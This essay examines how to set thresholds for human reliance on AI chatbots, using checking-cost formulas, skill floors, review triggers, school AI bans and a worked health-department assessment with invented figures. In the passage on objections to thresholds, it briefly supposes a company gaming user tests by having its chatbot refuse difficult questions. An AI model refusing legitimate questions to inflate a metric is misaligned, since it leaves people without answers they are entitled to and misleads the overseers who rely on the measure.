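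The need for individual skill also differs between pilots and people who use AI. When an autopilot disconnects, the two pilots may have only seconds to respond, so both must be able to fly. A patient who doubts an AI's answer can often wait until morning and phone a pharmacist. The pharmacist still has to be able to find the answer without AI, so the comparison with pilots is closest for pharmacists, doctors and others whose licensed work includes checking information for the public.

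Pilots also start from a high level of skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to people who thoroughly learned to fly by hand. The retired nurse in the diet example already has thorough training, so a rule about recent practice might suit her, but the other patient would need teaching first.

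## Choosing thresholds

Researchers have not agreed on how much reliance on AI is too much. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of harmful AI use and found that they used words such as "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" inconsistently, and that many measured something other than what they had defined. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) found at least seven questionnaires but no clear boundary between heavy and harmful use. The eight-question scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no cut-off points, so a higher score only means more dependence.

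*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that the threshold for overreliance is fairly clear for a single wrong answer, which someone either accepts or doesn't. That doesn't give a threshold for a person, because anyone who reads enough answers will accept some wrong ones. The amount of use doesn't give one either. When Sharma and colleagues looked for dependence in conversations with Claude, they did not count long conversations, or use across many areas of life, as evidence on their own.

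Padmakumar and colleagues came closest to setting a numerical threshold. They treated an average score of 0.33 ("partially correct") on questions about participants' own code as good enough understanding, then looked for the level of AI reliance at which scores fell below it. But they chose 0.33 as an illustration, and suggest that a real standard should come from testing programmers who stay productive over the long term. One participant who relied on AI for 65% of the estimated work still understood the code well enough, so the right cut-off for reliance also depends on why people use the tool.

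A threshold is easier to derive for a particular purpose, such as deciding when to check an answer or how many staff should be able to work without AI.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would find the error, $L$ is the loss if nobody finds it, and $c$ is the cost of checking.

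Suppose a check takes five minutes and the person values their time at $20 an hour, so the cost of a check, $c$, is $1.67. The check finds 70% of errors, and a missed error costs $200. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $200 = $2.80 on average, so it is worth doing. At an error rate of 0.5%, it saves only $0.70 and is not worth doing. The break-even error rate is about 1.2%.

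People who stop checking because a company has cut its chatbot's error rate from 2% to 0.5% are therefore responding sensibly, even though their logged verification rate would fall to zero. If everyone had to check one answer in five, they would check too little at the 2% error rate and too much at 0.5%. The break-even rate also depends on the stakes. The table varies only the loss and holds the cost and success rate fixed.

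| Loss from a missed error | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| $1 (film trivia) | Never |
| $200 | 1.2% |
| $5,000 (a wrong dose) | 0.05% |

The rule can also justify a troubling lack of checking. Suppose the retired nurse from the diet example can check an answer with $200 at stake in one minute and catch 90% of errors. Checking is worthwhile for her if the chatbot is wrong more than about 0.2% of the time. The other patient needs half an hour and catches only 20% of errors, so checking is worthwhile for him only if the chatbot is wrong more than 25% of the time. He is right to skip checks that would mostly fail, but he still can't tell when the chatbot is wrong. Telling him to check more would waste his time. He needs quicker checks that are more likely to work, such as a phone number for a dietitian or a link to the exact paragraph of a guideline.

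*The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that, in regulated firms, the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the number of errors does. It recommends asking vendors whether their system can detect its own errors and whether its citations can be traced. Most vendors already report accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide to how long a buyer's staff will spend on review.

People can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which is about AI systems that check each other's work, compares each level of checking with the one below it. Suppose that in the $200 example a one-minute glance at the source catches 40% of errors and the full five-minute check catches 70%. At an error rate of 2%, the glance costs $0.33 and prevents an average loss of $1.60. The other four minutes cost $1.33 but prevent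 only another $1.20, so the person should stop after the glance. At an error rate of 5%, those four minutes prevent another $3.00, so the full check is worthwhile.

### What happens when people misjudge the error rate

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a fuller version of the rule for office workers who review AI drafts. In its main example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with its consequences if nobody finds it. Checking saves time overall if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

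In this model, workers who know the error rate and check the right amount let through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI makes errors in 2% or 20% of them. As the AI improves, they spend less time checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the AI makes errors in fewer than 0.85% of drafts. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, but regulators could see AI get much better with no fall in the number of mistakes reaching the public, even if nobody is careless.

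Overtrust is more harmful than excessive doubt. Suppose the AI makes errors in more than 8.5% of drafts. Workers who underestimate its error rate tenfold save about 12 minutes per draft, but they lose about 33 minutes once the later consequences of missed errors are included. Workers who overestimate it tenfold lose only about seven minutes. A firm that measured only the time its staff spent on each draft would reward the overtrusting workers.

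Lijo tested how a misleading error rate affects an AI model that reviews briefs written by another AI. When the reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. People may react differently, but if they react the same way, a misleading error rate could do similar harm.

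The hardest part of using the rule is estimating $q$. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Showing that the error rate is below the 1.2% break-even rate in the chatbot example would take 250 correct answers in a row, all on the same kind of question. Few patients could run such a test, but a hospital or consumer group could, and could publish the results for each subject. It would also have to keep checking small random samples of answers, since the company may change the system.

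### When a few checkers protect everyone else

People who never check a newspaper article get some protection from the readers who do. Suppose 1% of an article's readers check a claim in it and half of those checks succeed, so each reader has a 0.5% chance of catching an error. The chance that at least one of $n$ readers catches it is

$$1-(1-0.005)^n$$

If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one of 1,000 readers catches it is 99%. For a personalized chatbot answer that only five people see, the chance is about 2.5%. Even if all five checked the answer, each with a 50% chance of catching the error, they would all miss it 3% of the time. So asking chatbot users to check more cannot fully replace a large readership.

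The formula assumes that readers act independently. If they all check with the same chatbot, or all share the misconception behind the error, 1,000 readers may be no more likely to catch it than one. Someone also has to act on the discovery. A newspaper can correct an article for everyone, but correcting a chatbot in one conversation may not change what it tells the next person who asks.

Similarly, the "informed minority" hypothesis in economics holds that a few customers who read a contract's terms are enough to stop companies from writing unfair ones. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether such a minority exists by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read little of it.

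If chatbot users checked answers as rarely as software shoppers opened license terms in the study by Bakos and colleagues, about one or two in 1,000, a group of 1,000 readers would have a 39% to 63% chance of catching an error, even if half of the checks succeeded. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms, because opening them took almost no effort. Adding more links to AI answers might therefore lead few more people to check them.

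Solving the formula for the share of readers who check gives a threshold. For 1,000 readers to have a 99% chance of catching an error, at least 0.92% of them must check, again assuming that half of the checks succeed. For personalized answers, a company could recreate a large readership by grouping similar answers and sending any correction to everyone in the group. Five readers in each of 200 conversations would then be as likely to catch an error as 1,000 readers of a single answer, provided the 200 answers contained the same error.

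### Setting floors by harm and recovery time

A floor is a minimum level of ability that a person or group has to keep up. How high it should be depends on how much harm a failure would do before people recovered from it. If $h$ is the harm done each day, the total is

$$H = h \times (\text{days until someone notices} + \text{days to recover})$$

People usually notice an outage at once, so the harm depends on how quickly they can manage without the AI. A systematic error, such as always giving the wrong dose for one drug, does harm until someone spots it.

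Suppose a hospital's AI starts to recommend a wrong dose for three patients a day. The hospital would need five days to correct the system and its records, and its directors want no more than 30 patients affected. Staff then have five days to notice, during which they will see 15 wrong answers. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they need to catch about 18% of wrong answers, assuming catches are independent. The hospital can measure their catch rate with a seeded-error test. If the rate is only 5%, the chance of noticing in time is 54%.

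Preparing for an outage requires a minimum number of people who can work without AI. If 40 urgent prescriptions arrive every hour and a pharmacist can check ten an hour unaided, the hospital needs four such pharmacists on duty. If each has a 10% chance of being absent, scheduling six gives a 98% chance that at least four turn up.

These numbers are invented, and the directors still have to decide how many affected patients are too many. But the method shows which skills need a floor. If people can relearn a skill in an afternoon and nobody comes to harm in the meantime, the floor can be close to zero. If learning or relearning it takes months, as it might for someone who never learned to read a clinical guideline, people need to have the skill before the AI fails.

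Whose ability matters depends on the setting. A hospital, unlike an airline, can set its floor for each shift instead of for each person. For patients at home, the most useful floor is often a minimum standard for a service, such as same-day access to a pharmacist for anyone with an urgent question about a medicine.

### Triggers for sudden changes

A trigger is a value or rate of change that starts a review. It can work even when nobody agrees on how much dependence is too much. Vasiliu describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which the share meeting the researchers' criteria for AI dependence rose from 17.1% to 24.2% over a semester. Even readers who doubt the criteria may want to know why the share rose.

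The first survey covered 5,057 adolescents and the second only 3,843. About 867 were dependent in the first survey and about 930 in the second. If everyone in the second survey had also taken the first, and everyone who dropped out was not dependent, the share among those who stayed would have risen only from 22.6% to 24.2%. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a trigger should compare the same people at both times.

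Triggers also need to allow for chance. Suppose 300 people take a seeded-error test each year, with one planted error each, and catch about 30% of the errors. A trigger set at a fall of five percentage points from one year to the next would go off about 9% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 people a year, such false alarms would happen less than 1% of the time.

A fall in checking may also be a sensible response to a better chatbot, so tracking the AI's accuracy alongside people's behavior would help. A review is most urgent when reliance rises and accuracy doesn't. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that such a gap may first appear in a serious case instead of in routine use. Regular tests that can trigger a review could reveal the gap earlier.

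Triggers miss slow losses. If a group's catch rate fell by two points a year, it would drop from 30% to 10% in ten years without ever setting off a trigger of five points a year. Triggers also miss people who never had the ability. For both reasons, they work best alongside a floor.

### Conventional cut-offs, as in merger law

Regulators can also choose a reasonable number and revise it later. US antitrust agencies have done this in their merger guidelines, using the same concentration index that measures a person's mix of channels, multiplied by 10,000. In a fact sheet on its draft merger guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) said that the guidelines first used such thresholds in 1982 and that courts then routinely cited them. The agencies mostly challenged mergers that went far beyond the limits, so in 2010 they raised the limits to match. The 2023 draft restored the stricter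 standard, which covers mergers that raise the index by 100 and leave it at 1,800 or more. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a legal guide, the 2023 guidelines still shape merger reviews.

These numbers therefore rest more on enforcement habits and the agencies' views about risk than on a measured point at which harm begins. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, say that their basis "remains unclear". They find theoretical and empirical support for considering only how much a merger changes concentration, not how high it already is. Wohlleben (2025) also finds that rules based only on the change may detect some price increases better than the 2023 guidelines do.

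That result doesn't carry over well to information. A merger is a single event that regulators can block, so it makes sense to ask what it would change. A patient who has always relied on one chatbot may need help even though his habits haven't changed.

The thresholds used in merger review don't carry over either. An index of 1,800 corresponds to a market of about 5.6 equally large companies. The woman who took half of her health questions to a chatbot and a quarter each to a pharmacist and a charity would score 3,750, yet her mix seems sensible.

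Regulators could still copy how merger law uses its cut-offs. A high concentration index is a reason for closer scrutiny, but the companies can argue that their merger is harmless. The European Commission treats the cut-offs in its draft merger guidelines as indicative only, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A health service could likewise look more closely at any clinic whose staff catch fewer than 20% of planted errors. Because that figure would be a guess, the service could publish its reasons so that others can criticize and correct them, and set a date for reconsidering the figure.

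### Objections to thresholds

Paternalism is a good objection to thresholds that individuals must meet, but a much weaker one to thresholds that place duties on institutions. Adults are entitled to take advice from whomever they like, and a government that told them how often to check it would be intruding. Labels can also do harm, and Vasiliu warns against treating ordinary behavior as a disorder. But if tests showed that most users could not trace a chatbot's medical claims, a regulator could require the company to show its sources, and users could still ignore them. People are also not choosing freely if they don't know how often the chatbot is wrong or have no one else to ask.

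In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's answer as one reason among others, and that doing so keeps them engaged and slows the loss of expertise. Lange rejects "AI Preemptionism", the view that a better AI should simply replace users' own judgment. One objection to Lange's position is that giving weight to one's own poorer judgment usually makes a decision worse.

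The checking rule suggests a compromise. Suppose a chatbot is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, a patient is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 97.7% of the time, so the patient would be unwise to overrule it. But the chance that it is wrong has risen from 1% to 2.3%, above the 1.2% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the $200 example. The patient's modest knowledge is useful because it helps him decide when to look something up. No floor is needed for a skill that doesn't help people notice failures and whose loss would do little harm in an outage.

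Once a measure has consequences, people try to improve the measure instead of what it is meant to capture. A company could redesign its page to attract more clicks on sources, and schools could train students on the errors they expect in the test. Tests are harder to game if an independent body runs them, keeps the planted errors secret and changes them each time. A company could still improve its users' scores by having its chatbot refuse difficult questions, so the testers should also record which questions people can no longer get answered.

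Disabled people and people using a second language may gain the most from AI, and a careless threshold could penalize them for it. A blind person who has a chatbot read a medicine leaflet aloud would do badly in a withdrawal test that gave her a printed one, but the result would mostly measure her eyesight. Testers should let people use their other aids, such as a screen reader or a human interpreter. They should still test these people, who may also be harmed most by an outage. If someone does badly even with their usual aids, the hospital or the company should have to provide an accessible alternative.

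### The school bans of September 2026

The two largest US school districts have already set limits on AI use without a measure of dependence. On September 2, 2026, New York City banned student-facing AI through eighth grade for the school year, while allowing some approved tools in high schools. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the district's enrollment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Education Week). The same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

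The limits came from public pressure. In March, New York proposed a "stoplight" system that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers, then paused the plan after a backlash from parents. In Walker (2026), *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, parents complain that schools are experimenting on children with unproven technology. Both districts had also blocked ChatGPT around the start of 2023 and softened their positions within the year. A coalition that supports New York's new restrictions still criticizes the policy for lacking metrics to evaluate tools.

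A ban sets the threshold at zero for some students and leaves others with few limits or none. It treats a chatbot that writes a student's essay the same as one that gives hints, although in the Turkish experiment only students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse afterwards. It is also hard to enforce, because generative AI is now part of Google Search, graphics programs, translation tools for English learners and software that reads text aloud (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Los Angeles told its students not to interact with Google's AI summaries, but they will still see them. A moratorium on district devices leaves students free to use chatbots at home.

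Supporters have a reasonable answer to some of this. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group urging caution, told Klein it is a "lazy argument" that schools shouldn't try to ban AI because it is everywhere. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove their products' worst features. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, hopes the moratoriums will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools, though she prefers rules set by schools or communities to a district-wide mandate. A temporary ban is a defensible precaution when nobody knows how much a tool harms children's learning.

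The case for it would be stronger if the districts used the year to test students' ability to find and check information without AI, once in the autumn and again in the spring, and compared the changes with those of similar students in cities that kept the tools. They would need to ask about use at home and report results separately for English learners and disabled students, who may have lost tools that helped them. Both districts have until the end of the school year to write longer-term policies. Without such tests, they will have little more evidence for choosing a limit than they had when they imposed the bans.

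## A worked assessment of one population

Suppose a city's health department is deciding whether to fund a phone line to pharmacists, classes on finding medical guidance, or neither, and wants better evidence than the school districts had. The example below follows its assessment from the question to the decision. The city, its residents and their scores are invented, but the named polls and experiments are real.

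The department wants to know which of the adults who ask a chatbot about health could still get the right answer about a non-prescription medicine if the chatbot gave a wrong one or stopped working. The assessment covers only these medicines because someone may know a lot about painkillers and little about diets.

### The sample

The department wants 600 people who ask a chatbot about health at least once a month, 200 in each of three groups. Group A is people with a long-term illness, Group B is everyone else aged 30 or over, and Group C is everyone else under 30. Another 200 people who don't ask chatbots about health serve as a rough comparison, since they may differ from the users in age and health.

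KFF (2026) reported in June that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly. If the city's rate is similar and the smallest group makes up a fifth of these users, the department would have to question about 3,450 adults to find 200 people in that group.

Many people will refuse to be tested. In the Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 86% of invited panel members took part, but the response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. Pew weights its results to match the population on characteristics such as age. But people who agree to an hour of tests may be more confident than those who refuse, and weighting can't fully correct for that, so the city's scores will probably look a little too good.

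### Four tests and their floors

Before anyone takes a test, the department publishes a minimum acceptable score for each measure, based on how much harm a mistake could do before someone noticed it.

1. **Access.** Each person looks for the official guidance behind five chatbot claims. Finding three is a pass. The floor is 60% of the group passing.
2. **Errors caught.** Each person sees ten chatbot answers, one of which contains a planted error. The floor is 40% of the group rejecting the wrong answer.
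3. **Channels.** Each person lists where they took their last 20 health questions. The floor is half of the group having at least 1.5 effective channels after the correction for shared errors. Someone who took 15 questions to a chatbot and five to a pharmacist would just reach 1.5.
4. **Performance without AI.** Each person answers ten new questions. Six right answers are a pass. The floor is 50% of the group passing.

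The department also decides that a group misses a floor only if the whole 95% interval around its score is below the floor. If the interval includes the floor, the result is "unclear".

All groups have to see the same planted errors, because some are much easier to spot than others. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about health, five of them wrong. The share of people who rejected a wrong answer ranged from 42% to 77%, depending on the answer. If one group had seen only the wrong answer about heartburn and another only the one about chest pain, the groups could have differed by 35 points because of the questions alone. The department therefore uses five errors and shows each one to 40 people in every group. Its pharmacists write the correct answers, whereas Denecke and Gabarron judged accuracy themselves without a clinician.

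The chatbot must also be presented the same way to everyone. On the clearer questions in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 90% of the chatbot's wrong advice when it was presented as a friend and 9% when it was presented as the health department.

### Two groups that usage and clicks rank wrongly

The department also logs two weeks of chatbot use. The invented results for Groups A and B are below.

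| | Floor | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions to a chatbot per week | – | 7 | 0.5 |
| Answers in which they click on a source | – | 3% | 15% |
| Access | 60% | 81% | 42% |
| Errors caught | 40% | 63% | 22% |
| Channels | 50% | 72% | 38% |
| Performance without AI | 50% | 63% | 38% |

Group A meets all four floors and Group B meets none, even though Group A asks a chatbot 14 times as many questions and clicks on a source a fifth as often. An official who saw only the first two rows would spend the money on Group A instead of Group B.

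Group B rejects 22% of wrong answers and 21% of correct ones, so its clicks don't seem to help it catch errors. It probably rejects answers because it doubts chatbots in general. Group A rejects only 9% of correct answers.

Group A's results don't show that daily use of a chatbot makes people more capable. People with a long-term illness have often spent years reading leaflets and talking to pharmacists, and they may have been this capable before chatbots existed. Some of them still need help, since 38 of the 200 couldn't find the official guidance.

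The department could not have saved money by asking people how well they judge health information. In KFF's June poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether health information from chatbots was true, compared with 51% of those who used it less or not at all. The poll did not test whether they could. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between people's trust in the answers and either their self-rated health literacy or their earlier use of chatbots for medical advice, though a study of 115 people could miss a modest link.

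### What 200 people can show

If 60% of 200 randomly chosen people pass a test, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.068$$

or about seven percentage points either way. The true figure for the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

Real surveys have wider margins than the simple formula gives, because weighting for people who are harder to reach adds uncertainty. In March, KFF gave a margin of six points for the 458 people who had used AI for health, where the formula gives at most 4.6. In the June poll, the margin for 399 adults under 30 was seven points, where the formula gives 4.9. The city's margin of seven points could therefore easily be nine or ten. Groups A and B are far enough from the floors that their results would stay the same.

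Differences between groups are harder to measure. With 200 people in each group, the department has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points, or 18 to 20 points if its margins are as wide as KFF's. The 39-point gap in access between Groups A and B is easily large enough to detect. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,500 people in each group, even with the simple formula.

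This matters for the claim that Group A does nearly as well as non-users without AI. Suppose 66% of the non-users pass that test, compared with 63% of Group A. The gap is three points, but the data are consistent with Group A being anywhere from 12 points worse to six points better. The department can say that Group A is above the floor, but it can't rule out that chatbots have made these people worse at working without AI. To measure the gap to within five points, it would need about 700 people in each group.

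If the department repeated the assessment next year with another 200 people per group, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a five-point fall. Testing the same people again would improve those odds.

### A group whose measures disagree

Group C, the adults under 30, asks a chatbot three health questions a week and clicks on a source in 8% of answers. It scores 74% on access, 64% on channels and 62% without AI, all above the floors. But it catches only 24% of the planted errors, about the same as Group B.

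Its members may trust the chatbot and not look anything up, or they may look things up and miss the conflict. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives some support to both explanations. When the chatbot in that experiment was wrong, people were less likely to get the right answer if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they knew more about chatbots.

The first explanation fits Group C's other scores better. Its members can find the guidance, and most of them answer new questions correctly without a chatbot suggesting an answer. They also reject only 6% of the correct answers, so unlike Group B they reject wrong answers much more often than right ones. KFF's March poll also supports this explanation. It found that 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults, though this is only a weak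 sign of trust.

The department could also check whether one or two of the five errors account for the low score. With 40 people per error, the margin would be about 13 points, so the department could detect only a large difference.

A second experiment can decide between the two explanations. The department recruits another 200 people under 30 and shows them new answers, each again containing one error. It tells a random half to look up every answer before giving their own, and gives the other half no such instruction. With 100 people in each half, it can reliably detect a gap of about 20 points.

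If the instructed half catches about 60% of the errors, Group C can check answers but usually doesn't. The department could then publish a list of subjects that chatbots often get wrong, or ask companies to show the relevant sentence from the leaflet beside the answer. If the instructed half still catches only about a quarter, people are reading the right page without noticing that it contradicts the chatbot. They would need teaching, or a pharmacist to ask. A result of around 40% would suggest that both problems are common.

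The department also has to track the share of correct answers that the instructed half rejects. If that share rises from 6% to 40%, the instruction has mostly made people suspicious.

### One score or four

City councillors will probably ask for one number, and there are good reasons to give them one. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) lists advantages of a single score, including that it is easier to interpret than many separate ones and helps the public hold governments to account. The Center for Global Development also argues that simple indices can bring about change and work best when they cover a single issue. The four measures arguably do, since they all concern the same ability.

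There is also a statistical case for combining the measures into one score. According to a World Bank blog post on development research, combining outcomes usually makes real effects easier to detect and reduces the number of separate tests. The department runs 12 tests, comparing four measures with their floors in each of three groups. If every group were exactly at its floors, each test would have about a 2.5% chance of a false miss. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false miss would be about 26%, compared with about 7% if each group had a single score.

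One problem with averaging is that a high score on one measure can cancel out a low score on another. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four, so both average 6. The table shows a milder case in Group C. The last column applies the same calculation to the four floors.

| Way of combining the scores | Group A | Group B | Group C | Floors |
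|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 70 | 35 | 56 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 69 | 34 | 52 | 49 |
| Average with half the weight on errors caught | 68 | 31 | 45 | 47 |
| Number of floors missed | 0 | 4 | 1 | – |

Group C passes on a simple average, although three quarters of its members accepted a wrong answer about a medicine. A group that scored 56% on every measure would have the same average but catch more than twice as many errors.

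The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalizes a low score more heavily. In the handbook's example, it gives the uneven country 2.14 and the even one 6. The Human Development Index, which combines countries' income, education and life expectancy, switched to the geometric mean in 2010. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, it switched because the old average treated the three as perfect substitutes. Group C still passes on the geometric mean, because 24% is not low enough to outweigh its three good scores.

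Group C fails if half of the total weight goes to errors caught, so the verdict depends on a choice that the department could make either way. The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements". In its ranking of countries by technology, South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights from one method of collecting expert opinion. *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), a note from the International Panel on Social Progress, explains that without a theory of the goal, people fall back on convention, such as equal weights. Wydick (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, makes the same complaint about indices in economics.

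One reason not to let measures of epistemic independence offset each other is that people who never doubt a chatbot's answer have no reason to look for other guidance, even if they could find it. A high access score therefore does little to protect them from the chatbot's mistakes. An article from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives quotes a commission on measuring economic performance, which used the example of a car with one meter that adds its speed to its remaining fuel. The driver needs to see both numbers, because an empty tank and speeding have different remedies.

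Ravallion (2012), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, doubts that a single index adds much to a "dashboard" that shows its parts separately, though he accepts that an index is appealingly simple and may reduce worries about errors in the parts. The chairs of an expert group at the OECD also recommend a dashboard for judging how well a country is doing.

Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) propose a compromise, which is to publish an interval instead of one number. Its width depends on how far strengths are allowed to make up for weaknesses. A simple version would run from a group's lowest score to its average, which gives 63 to 70 for Group A, 22 to 35 for Group B and 24 to 56 for Group C. Councillors could quickly see that something is wrong in Group C. The department should still use the four separate scores to decide what to do, since the interval doesn't show which ability is missing.

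### What to do about each pattern

The table covers the three groups and some other results that the department might have found.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, few clicks, all floors met (Group A) | People rely on the chatbot but could manage without it | Test the same people again in a year |
| Light use, more clicks, all floors missed (Group B) | People open sources but can't use them to judge an answer | Offer a pharmacist phone line now, and teaching |
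| Only errors caught is below its floor (Group C) | People trust the chatbot too much, or don't recognize a conflict | Tell a random half to look up every answer |
| Errors caught is high, but access is low | People notice problems but can't settle them | Give them a phone number or a direct link to the guidance |
| People reject wrong and right answers about equally often | General suspicion | Show them where the chatbot is reliable and where it isn't |
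| Only channels is below its floor | People can judge answers but rarely use another source | Check whether they could reach one during an outage |
| The interval around a score includes the floor | Too few people to tell | Test more people before spending money |
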